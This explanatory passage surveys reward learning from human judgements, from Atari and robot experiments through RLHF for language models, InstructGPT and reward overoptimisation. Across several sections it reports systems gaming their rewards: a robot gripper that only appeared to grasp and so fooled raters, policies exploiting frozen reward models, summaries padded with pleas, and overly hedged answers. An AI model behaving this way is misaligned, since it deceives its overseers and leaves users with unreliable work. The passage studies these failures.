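Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge. When neither clip contains a reward, a judge has no reason to prefer one, so more comparisons don't help. The best results, averaging about 3,000 points, came from adding demonstrations and automatically preferring the expert's clips to the beginner's. The same learning method with demonstrations and the real score averaged 4,640. Ibarz and colleagues caution that the two runs had very different amounts of feedback, because the comparisons covered less than 1% of the policy's experience. Even so, the result gives no reason to replace a correct score with judgements about clips.

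| Method | Human contribution | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, no bonus (Burda and colleagues) | None | 2,497 |
| RND (Burda and colleagues) | None | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore, restoring states (Ecoffet and colleagues) | None specific to the game | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, restoring states (Ecoffet and colleagues) | Knowledge of what to track | 1,731,645 |
| Go-Explore, playing its way back (Ecoffet and colleagues) | Knowledge of what to track | 97,728 |
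| Learned reward (Ibarz and colleagues) | Demonstrations, with comparisons made by a program | About 3,000 |
| Real score (Ibarz and colleagues) | Demonstrations | 4,640 |

The methods differed in their amount of practice and test conditions, so the table can't rank them precisely. It does show that programs could beat the average human player without demonstrations, and that demonstrations didn't guarantee a high score.

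Comparisons made by people worked worse than those made by the program. The raters marked down clips in which the explorer died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying, and the policy became passive. In games that were hard to explore, raters also preferred clips in which the player seemed to be heading somewhere useful. This trapped policies in repetitive behaviour, which Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits". In earlier work, however, raters' informal shaping had helped in the racing game Enduro. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were wrong, and Montezuma's Revenge was unusually sensitive to these mistakes.

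Policies could also hack the learned reward. When Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating a successful reward model and trained a new policy against it, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. Continuing to collect comparisons during training kept this from lasting. The game's own score did not have this flaw, so here learning a reward from judgements created a problem that people had to keep correcting.

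### Robots that practise in real time

The main RND experiments used 1.97 billion frames of play, or about a year at the game's normal speed. Many simulators running in parallel can generate that much play quickly, but a robot has to practise in real time, and somebody has to put the parts back after each attempt. Human guidance is therefore much more useful for training a robot than for training a program to play Atari.

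Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained real robot arms with a system called HIL-SERL. For each task, a person first steered the robot through examples of success and failure, which usually took about five minutes. The researchers used these examples to train a classifier to recognise a finished job in camera images, and its output served as a sparse reward. They then recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations and let the robot practise. When it got stuck or was heading for failure, a person briefly took over with a hand controller. These corrections became training data, and people made fewer of them as the policy improved.

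Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, including plugging in a memory card, assembling part of a car dashboard with two arms, and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Fitting a timing belt over its pulleys took 6 hours. The robots succeeded in all 100 test trials on every individual task, and in all 10 trials of assembling a complete IKEA shelf. These results are impressive, though a robot that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in 100 trials in a row.

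Luo and colleagues removed parts of the human help on three of the tasks:

| Task | Training time of full system | No human guidance | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Assembling a dashboard | 2 hours | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 0% | 100% | 100% |

For the first two tasks, a few demonstrations with corrections worked better than many demonstrations without them, while for flipping, the demonstrations were enough. A correction shows the robot what to do after its own mistakes, in situations that an expert's demonstration may never reach.

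Copying people wasn't enough alone. Across all the tasks, policies that only imitated human data succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. On most tasks, they had as many demonstrations and corrections as HIL-SERL did. HIL-SERL did better because the robot also practised. People helped it reach its first successes, and the reward then favoured actions that succeeded more reliably and sooner.

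Later work has applied a similar approach to longer household and factory tasks. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that starts from a large model trained on tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations. The robot then practises a particular task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The robot receives a penalty of 1 for every step and a large extra penalty for a failed attempt, so the best policy is to succeed quickly.

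A second network learns to predict how many steps remain before success. The system scores an action by adding the rewards over the next few steps to the predicted value of the situation after those steps, then subtracting the predicted value of the situation before the action. This has the same form as the shaping formula with γ = 1, but the potentials come from data instead of a designer's guess.

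After this training, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The full method more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. People took over during some of the practice, but Amin and colleagues see these corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and help exploration. Taking over disrupts the robot, and even expert operators can't improve subtler qualities such as overall speed.

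Researchers are still trying to get more from each human correction. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of five real manipulation tasks with 20 demonstrations, then combines practice with human corrections. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises earlier systems for applying reinforcement learning to a whole task instead of dividing it into stages, and for doing too little to handle changes in the camera images.

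Demonstrations and corrections saved the robot from an impractically long search for a way to plug in the memory card. With unlimited attempts and spare parts, it could eventually have inserted the card correctly by chance, and the classifier would have rewarded it. Neither this task nor Montezuma's Revenge needed such guidance to settle what counts as success. People did have to show the robot's classifier what a finished job looks like, but they had no real disagreement to resolve.

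Laundry is less clear-cut because someone has to decide what a properly folded shirt looks like. In one test, Amin and colleagues counted a T-shirt as correctly folded only if the collar faced up. More practice could make the robot fold faster, but it couldn't establish which way the collar should face.

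## The simulated backflip: learning a goal from human comparisons

A camera image can show whether a robot has put a memory card in its slot. A backflip is harder to score because the goal is a whole movement. Most people can tell a good backflip from a clumsy one, but a designer writing a reward function has to describe a good one in terms of joint angles and speeds.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without giving it any such description. They showed a person pairs of short video clips and asked which clip was closer to a backflip. The robot learned from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour to make. Christiano and colleagues described the method in the paper that gave the earlier examples of the egg and the table. Developers later used the method to train language models.

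### How the training works

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which is better.
3. The system fits a reward model to the person's choices, and this model supplies the predicted rewards for the first process.

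The person can also call a pair a tie or say that they can't compare the clips. If they can't compare them, the system discards the pair. At first the policy acts at random, so the person is choosing between clips of random movement. As the policy improves, the person compares finer details of the movement.

The system trains several reward models on different samples of people's choices, then has people compare the pairs of clips for which the models' predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

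The robot practised backflips for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The 900 pairs of clips add up to about 45 minutes of video, so the reward model had to score nearly all of the practice without human help.

W. Bradley Knox, who later led the review of driving rewards, and Peter Stone designed an earlier system called TAMER that also learned to predict human feedback. *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019) explains that TAMER always takes the action with the highest predicted immediate feedback and ignores what happens afterwards. Knox and Stone reasoned that people already consider long-term effects when they judge an action. This design avoids the mistake that kept the thirsty creature at the water.

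TAMER's approach can work quickly. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes training a program to play Atari bowling, and every program matched or beat its trainer's average score. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train policies that need far more practice than a person could watch. Their system adds up the predicted rewards over time, so a policy can learn actions that are rewarded only later.

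### Turning choices into rewards

The system needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo rating system in chess. The reward model gives every step of a clip a number, and adding these gives the clip's total, R. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

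where exp(R) means 2.718… raised to the power R. If the totals are 2.0 and 1.0, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%.

Training then reduces a *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicted the choices. For each choice, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the clip the person picked:

Person picks clip 1: −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31

Person picks clip 2: −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31

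The loss is larger when the person picks clip 2, so that choice changes the reward model more. The change lowers the predicted reward for the behavior in clip 1 and raises it for the behavior in clip 2.

People sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious. If the two clips' totals were 10 and 0, one slip would produce a loss of 10 and could badly distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which reduces the loss for that slip to about 3.

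The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change the result when both clips are equally long, but it can make a large difference to a policy. In a race, a big enough bonus for every step would make it better never to finish. The researchers avoided this by centring the predicted rewards on zero and making every attempt the same length. They also wanted a fixed length because ending an attempt whenever the robot fell over could teach the policy that falling was bad without any human feedback.

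The size of the difference depends on how consistently people choose. If they pick the first clip three times out of four, the best-fitting difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. If they always pick it, a larger difference always fits better, so only other features of the training limit it. This is why comparisons couldn't settle the crash penalty in the driving example. Clips that mix good and bad events can reveal some trade-offs, such as whether passing two cars makes up for one collision, but a clip of one or two seconds can't show a crash risk of one in 1,000.

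### Results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues measured how well this worked using tasks that already had a reward. They hid that reward from the system and used it only to score the trained policies. They also ran the experiments with a program that compared the clips using the hidden reward, as Ibarz and colleagues did later.

On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as policies trained on the real reward. Policies trained on 1,400 comparisons from the program did slightly better than those trained on the real reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before a reward.

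Each result with human judges came from a single training run, and one of the researchers judged two of the eight tasks. Contractors judged the others, following precise instructions. For a two-legged robot, they had to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and break ties by the centre's height. The researchers had in effect written a reward in English and asked people to apply it. The experiment shows that a few hundred comparisons can convey a known goal, but it doesn't show that people can supply a goal nobody could have defined.

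The real rewards also included a penalty for using too much force in the joints. The researchers removed it because people can't see force in a video.

The results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. On most games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number from the program or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer from the program. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 of the program's comparisons were enough to match or come close to training on the score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, policies trained on comparisons improved a lot but never matched those trained on the score. DeepMind's post about the work, *Learning through human feedback*, however, lists Breakout and Qbert as games where the method failed completely.

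### Why people helped in Enduro and failed in Qbert

In the racing game Enduro, players score by overtaking other cars. A policy acting at random rarely overtakes, so it rarely scores. The program that replaced the human judge could not usefully compare clips in which nobody overtook. People tended to prefer the clip in which the car was getting closer to overtaking. Their choices rewarded progress that did not change the score, and the resulting policy outperformed one trained on the score with the same type of algorithm.

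People were doing reward shaping without calculating any potentials. This had no guarantee of preserving the goal, but it worked in Enduro. The score already specified the goal well, and DQN, which learned from the score, achieved results comparable to those from human feedback. Human judgement therefore made up for a weakness in one learning algorithm.

In another experiment on the same game, people did change the goal. Christiano and colleagues trained a car to stay level with the other cars, which earns few points. After about 1,300 comparisons, it stayed almost exactly level much of the time, although it did worse when the background changed. A designer could probably have written this reward too, using the distance to the nearest car, but training on the game's score would not have produced this behavior.

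In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. Policies trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. The researchers suggest that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge. That seems likely, because the program also compared short clips, and policies trained on its comparisons eventually did nearly as well as those trained on the score. The program used the exact reward in each clip, while a person had to judge it by watching less than two seconds of play.

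Longer clips might have helped. Christiano and colleagues found that the extra context often made longer Atari clips easier for people to compare. But longer clips also take more time to watch, and each second of video contributes less to training the reward model.

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested how much mistakes matter by programming imperfect judges for four simulated robot tasks. One judge gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another was more likely to be wrong when the clips were close in quality, and a third gave the most weight to the end of each clip. They tested two learning methods, one an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Both worked fairly well when the answers were correct, but often poorly when some were wrong.

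Random answers are right half the time, so the 10% allowance for them covers errors in only 5% of clear cases, the low end of the range that Ibarz and colleagues found. Letting people skip a pair is one way to reduce mistakes. On a four-legged walking robot, Lee and colleagues got better results from judges who skipped unhelpful pairs or declared ties than from a judge who always picked the better clip.

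### Could someone have written a reward for the backflip?

The backflip had no existing reward, so it should be a better test of whether people can teach what they can't define. Christiano and colleagues say that it's unclear how anyone would write a reward for it by hand. But OpenAI's post, which Christiano co-wrote, has a footnote in which the team did just that. It took them two hours, and the robot learned to do a backflip. They published the formula, which amounts to

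reward = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1m + 0.05s)

Here b is how fast the robot rotates backwards, h is its height, m measures how hard its motors drive the joints in the direction they are already moving, and s is its backward speed.

In a made-up example where m and s are zero, a robot rotating at a speed of 5 and a height of 1.2 earns 5 × 1.36 = 6.8 per step. At the same speed but a height of 0.2, it still earns 5.3. The formula mostly rewards fast backward rotation, with a modest bonus for doing it in the air, and has no term for landing upright.

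The team thought the result was much less elegant than the backflip trained on human comparisons, which landed upright each time and was ready to repeat. This supports the claim that comparisons took less human time and produced a backflip the researchers liked better, which is weaker than the claim in the paper. The researchers judged the backflips by eye and had also supplied the comparisons, so the robot had learned their taste. They did not ask people outside the team, who might have agreed with them.

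Two hours is also a short time to spend on a reward. A system like Eureka could now test many formulas in search of a better one, though someone would still have to look at the backflips or define a measure of success. The backflip shows that people can convey details of style, such as a clean landing, without first thinking of them all, but it doesn't show that some goals are impossible to write down.

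### Why feedback has to continue during training

Christiano and colleagues also tested gathering all the comparisons at the start of training. The program made these comparisons, so human mistakes can't explain the results. In Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. Its rallies repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely.

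A beginner at Pong constantly misses the ball and rarely wins a point. The early clips therefore probably showed many lost points and few won ones, so the reward model learned only part of the goal. Once the policy stopped missing, it reached situations that no one had judged. DeepMind explains that the reward model may then overestimate the reward, which trains the policy to keep returning to those situations.

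With continuing feedback, somebody would soon compare a winning shot with a rally that scored no points, and the reward model would learn the difference. Christiano and colleagues could collect comparisons less often as training went on. In the Atari experiments, they planned for the rate to halve by 5 million steps and fall to about a tenth of its initial value by 45 million. They also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new behaviour would have enough influence on it.

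Unlike the game's own score, a learned reward needs continued human feedback, because it is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged, and training constantly produces new behaviour.

But more feedback doesn't help when people misjudge what they see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people watching preferred these clips, and the reward model correctly predicted that they would. More comparisons from the same camera would have trained the robot to make the false grasp more convincing.

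The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. They did not change the training method. A written reward might have been better, because a program in a simulation can read the object's exact position and check whether it has left the table, regardless of the camera angle. People had to judge the grasp only because the system had no reward for lifting the object.

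### Does a suitable reward always exist?

Fitting a reward model to people's choices assumes that some reward could explain those choices. This assumption is close to the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. If a goal can't be expressed as a sum of rewards, comparisons won't help, because the reward model still assigns each step a single number.

The housework example from Abel and colleagues can be made harder. Suppose the robot again cleans two rooms with a loud or a quiet machine, but its owner now wants it to use each machine exactly once, in either order. Let L₁ and Q₁ be the rewards for using the loud and quiet machines in the first room, and L₂ and Q₂ the rewards in the second. The four plans earn:

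Acceptable: L₁ + Q₂ and Q₁ + L₂

Unacceptable: L₁ + L₂ and Q₁ + Q₂

The two acceptable plans have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable plans can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. No set of rewards can change this, including a small penalty for the loud machine, which helped in the earlier version.

Someone comparing videos of the whole job would easily pick an acceptable plan every time. But if the reward model scores each room separately, half of these choices raise the reward for the loud machine and half lower it. The best fit gives both machines the same reward, so the model predicts a 50% chance for every choice, even though the owner chose consistently.

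The robot could learn this goal if its reward for the second room depended on which machine it had used in the first. Christiano and colleagues mention that a reward model could take a whole sequence of observations as input, but the one they used for Atari took only the last four frames, so it couldn't have learned a goal that depended on anything earlier.

Abel and colleagues checked whether goals with no matching reward are rare by generating random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial worlds, usually with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. Sets containing very different policies were the hardest to express as a reward. Random sets aren't much like human goals, so the experiment can't show how often the problem comes up in practice. A more natural goal, "always move in the same direction, whichever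 it is", also has no matching reward.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the exact conditions. A person's preferences between outcomes match some reward for single steps, with a discount that may vary from step to step, if and only if they meet these five requirements:

1. *Completeness*: the person can compare any two outcomes, even if only to call them equally good.
2. *Transitivity*: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
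3. *Independence*: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
4. *Continuity*: if B is between A and C in value, some odds of getting A rather than C are exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the strength of preference between them by a fixed number from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

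The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that every complete history can be assigned a number. The fifth allows that number to be divided into rewards for separate steps. The owner of the two machines violates the fifth, because using the loud machine first reverses which machine is better in the second room.

Ordinary limits can break the third requirement. Suppose a taxi firm wants as much profit as possible with an average of no more than two complaints a day. Plan A earns 10 a day with one complaint, and plan B earns 20 with three. B exceeds the limit, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the taxis stay in the garage. A then averages 5 with half a complaint, and B averages 10 with one and a half. Both meet the limit, so the firm prefers B. A reward that subtracts a fixed penalty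 for each complaint can't produce both preferences, because the penalty would have to be above 5 for the first and below 5 for the second.

Skalse and Abate conclude from goals like these, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, that the hypothesis is wrong. They prove that no standard reward can express certain goals with several objectives, goals that involve avoiding risk, or *modal* goals, which depend on what a system could do as well as on what it does. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* excludes similar cases from its definition of a goal. The two papers mostly agree on the mathematics but disagree about which preferences should count as goals, and a complaint limit seems like a sensible one.

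Using human judges doesn't avoid the first requirement either. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, judges could say that two clips couldn't be compared, but the system discarded those answers. The reward model still gave each clip a number, and so ranked them anyway.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest treating rewards as a language for expressing preferences. A reward of 7 means nothing until someone specifies how rewards combine and which preferences the totals represent. Logical rules and computer programs are other languages for this, and some can express goals that a sum of rewards can't. A sum of rewards was clearly good enough for the backflip. The failures in Qbert, in Pong and with the gripper came from what the judges saw and when they saw it, so we don't need to assume that rewards couldn't express those goals.

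### When people's choices conflict

Inconsistent choices are a more practical problem. Suppose three judges compare three backflips, A, B, and C. The first cares most about height and ranks them A, B, C. The second cares about the landing and ranks them B, C, A. The third cares about speed and ranks them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

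*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a cycle with these proportions to show what goes wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-to-one preference requires a reward difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. Matching all three preferences would require the differences from A to B to C and back to A to add up to about 2.08, but the differences around any cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three backflips the same reward.

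A tie may be a fair answer for these three judges, but it makes the backflips look equally good when each judge had a clear favourite. More comparisons of the same kind won't necessarily reveal the different groups of judges. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify these groups, and that people would have to rank at least three options at a time. One person can also produce a cycle by judging height in one comparison and the landing in the next.

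A more detailed reward model can make the conflict worse. A model that can't distinguish A from C doesn't have to fit the full cycle, but it also misses a real difference between them. Dong and colleagues found this trade-off in data on people's preferences among jokes, types of sushi and chatbot answers. Total error was often lowest for models with an intermediate level of detail.

The fitted reward can also be wrong in a more harmful way than a tie. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when judges' attention varies from one comparison to the next, the reward can rank options in the opposite order from the one people would choose after careful thought. A habit that affects every comparison in the same way, such as always favouring a familiar format, causes no cycles, and the Bradley–Terry model can fit it exactly. Likewise, if every judge mistook a gripper in front of an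 object for a grasp, their choices would be consistent and the reward model could predict all of them.

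## Summaries and instructions: human judgement in language models

A good summary, like a backflip, is easier to recognise than to define. Researchers have often scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words or short phrases a summary shares with a reference summary.

Suppose the reference summary is "My landlord has not fixed the fridge". The summary "My landlord has fixed the fridge" contains six of those seven words but means the opposite. "The refrigerator is still broken" is true but shares only one word with the reference. Training a policy to maximize ROUGE would favor the false summary.

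The reference can also be a poor summary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked labellers to rate summaries of news articles from a widely used dataset. The labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference. The researchers looked at 20 cases where the ratings differed most. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed readers had seen the headline, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article.

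ROUGE also became less useful as summaries improved. When a model that imitated people wrote two summaries of a Reddit post, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one labellers preferred about 57% of the time. For summaries by a model trained on human preferences, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The researchers' reward models still matched the labellers' choices 62% of the time.

### Imitating summaries or learning from preferences

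Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. Some models only learned to imitate these summaries. Others learned to imitate them first and then trained against a reward model fitted to labellers' choices between pairs of summaries. The researchers published almost 65,000 of these choices.

Labellers preferred summaries from one model trained on preferences to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time. The model had 1.3 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Labellers preferred summaries from a model ten times larger that was trained by imitation only 43% of the time. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Its summaries were longer, which labellers tended to like, but they still preferred them about 65% of the time after the researchers corrected for length.

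A model trained to imitate examples can hardly do better than those examples. Labellers gave top marks to 23% of the Reddit authors' summaries, 20% of those from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate them, and 45% of those from the model of the same size trained on human preferences. A labeller can choose the better of two summaries even if both are better than anything the original author would have written.

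The comparison with ROUGE was less direct, because the researchers didn't train a policy on it. They had a model write up to 2,048 summaries of a post and picked the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*. When they picked by ROUGE, the quality of the summaries stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they picked by a reward model.

These results don't prove that comparisons are a better use of people's time than demonstrations. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, while the demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had already written. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required people to spend as much time writing careful summaries, and that they couldn't afford this.

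### What happened when training went too far

To find out when the reward model stopped being reliable, the researchers trained several policies against an early version of it, some much more heavily than others. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the predicted scores kept rising but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries labellers considered worse.

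One post was by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. The overtrained policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest". It then included a complaint about a "policy" and ended with "pls". The overtrained policy's other summaries used many of the same phrases, and several ended with pleas for help.

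A later test suggests that the begging may have come from the reward model. The researchers took summaries of embarrassing stories, whose writers weren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time. The gymnastics summary was produced with a different reward model, so the connection is only a guess. But many of the Reddit posts did ask for advice, and a reward model could easily learn that good summaries end with a plea.

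*Overoptimisation* is training against a learned reward until its score rises while real quality falls. The same thing happened in the Atari experiments when Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating the reward model. The failure is easy to see here because the text is so strange.

### How RLHF works for a language model

Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. RLHF then has four steps:

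1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and people choose between them or rank them.
3. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices.
4. The model from step 1 answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

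The policy in step 4 is the language model, and each action is choosing a token. The reward model scores only the finished answer, so a summary of 40 tokens gets one score for 40 actions. This is the credit assignment problem again. However, the policy can already write sensible English when training starts, so most of its attempts get a useful score.

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it doesn't have to learn English from the comparisons. Its last layer is replaced by one that produces a single number. Developers fit it with the same preference formula as in the backflip experiment.

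Ranking several answers at once saves time. A labeller who ranks four answers provides six comparisons, and one who ranks nine provides 36. But these comparisons overlap, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that shuffling them together as if they were unrelated made the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for each prompt together.

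### The penalty for drifting

In step 4, developers usually subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from the model it started as. The full reward is

R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives this answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

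Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy can give either of two answers:

First answer: score 3.0, log-ratio 20, so R = 3.0 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.0

Second answer: score 2.0, log-ratio 5, so R = 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5

The second answer gets a higher reward despite its lower score. A log-ratio of 20 means the policy is about 485 million times as likely as the starting model to give the first answer, while it is about 148 times as likely to give the second.

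The result depends on β. In this example, the two answers get the same reward when β is about 0.067, and below that the first gets the higher reward. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05, which would give the first answer 2.0 and the second 1.75. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

The penalty discourages the policy from giving the same few answers every time, and it keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives the second reason for the penalty. The policy that wrote the gymnastics summary had drifted until its average log-ratio was about 250. At a β of 0.1, the penalty would have been 25 points per summary.

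But the penalty doesn't depend on an answer's quality. It treats an unusually good answer the same as an unusually bad one if the starting model was equally unlikely to give them. It also allows large changes. In theory, training settles where every answer earns the same reward after the penalty. At a β of 0.1, if one answer scores 1 point more than another, its probability relative to the other can therefore grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reward model is wrong about that 1-point difference, the penalty won't correct the mistake.

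### InstructGPT

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced more story ideas. Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 versions that did as users asked. The version trained on human preferences wrote the frog story.

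OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to about 33,000. Most of the prompts used for ranking came from its customers. The model practised on another 31,000 prompts, without human labels, during reinforcement learning.

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. So GPT-3 already had some ability to follow instructions, which a better prompt could bring out.

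Fine-tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, though this leaves out the cost of the labellers. The fine-tuning also made the model worse at some standard language tests. Raising β didn't fully reverse this decline, but mixing in more training on predicting ordinary text reversed most of it.

The researchers also trained two versions of GPT-3, each on a different collection of existing language tasks, such as classifying text and answering questions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. Such collections favour tasks that a computer can mark, but classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while about 57% asked for brainstorming or open-ended writing. The case for human judgement is strong here because most of what users asked for had no simple check.

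Human judgement also introduced faults. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict it accurately and listed many factors that could affect the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect their own instructions caused this. They had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, so labellers may have favoured hedged answers even when the facts were clear. The reward model would then have learned to score hedged answers more highly.

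### Whose judgement was it?

Labellers who provided the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they had chosen at random between two answers, they would have agreed 50% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard and the labellers judged independently, this rate would mean that each labeller chose the more popular answer about 84% of the time. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so labellers were probably close to unanimous on some and evenly split on others.

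People can disagree even when they want the same thing. The researchers in the summary project agreed with each other 73% of the time, but about 95% in cases they had discussed. Discussion may have helped them notice mistakes, or led them to a shared standard that others would reject. Taking the majority view of three labellers also raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% to 77%. To save money, both projects usually collected only one opinion per comparison, so the training data rarely showed which comparisons people disagreed on.

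Ouyang and colleagues chose their labellers partly for how often they agreed with the researchers, which could have inflated the labellers' agreement with one another. But a second group, hired through the same companies without screening, agreed with one another even more often, at 77.3%. This group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. Reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. The models had therefore learned more than the habits of a few individuals, although all the labellers came from similar backgrounds.

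The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and about 96% of the data was in English. They judged answers to other people's prompts without knowing how those people would use the answers. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, many of whom had joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. A customer's interests can also differ from those of its users. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people talking for as long as possible.

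OpenAI's researchers also had a large influence, because they wrote the instructions and answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. They told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with a particular group of people rather than with human values in general.

In the 2019 project, labellers had approved of summaries that the researchers considered poor, and the models had learned to copy sentences from the text. Stiennon and colleagues therefore supervised their labellers closely, with detailed instructions, regular feedback and video calls, and dismissed those who performed worst. They also had labellers write down what they understood from each summary before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities that were easy to miss once they had read it. In the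 end, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The labellers were careful, but they were applying the researchers' idea of a good summary. That's reasonable for Reddit posts but much harder to defend for political or moral questions, where a majority view can also override the views of the people most affected by an answer.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring exactly when a policy starts to overoptimise would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used 100,000 comparisons from this model to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and used the gold model to measure the real result.

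They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of its average log-ratio. For best-of-n, the average log-ratio is at most about log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R followed two simple curves, where a and b are numbers fitted to the data:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

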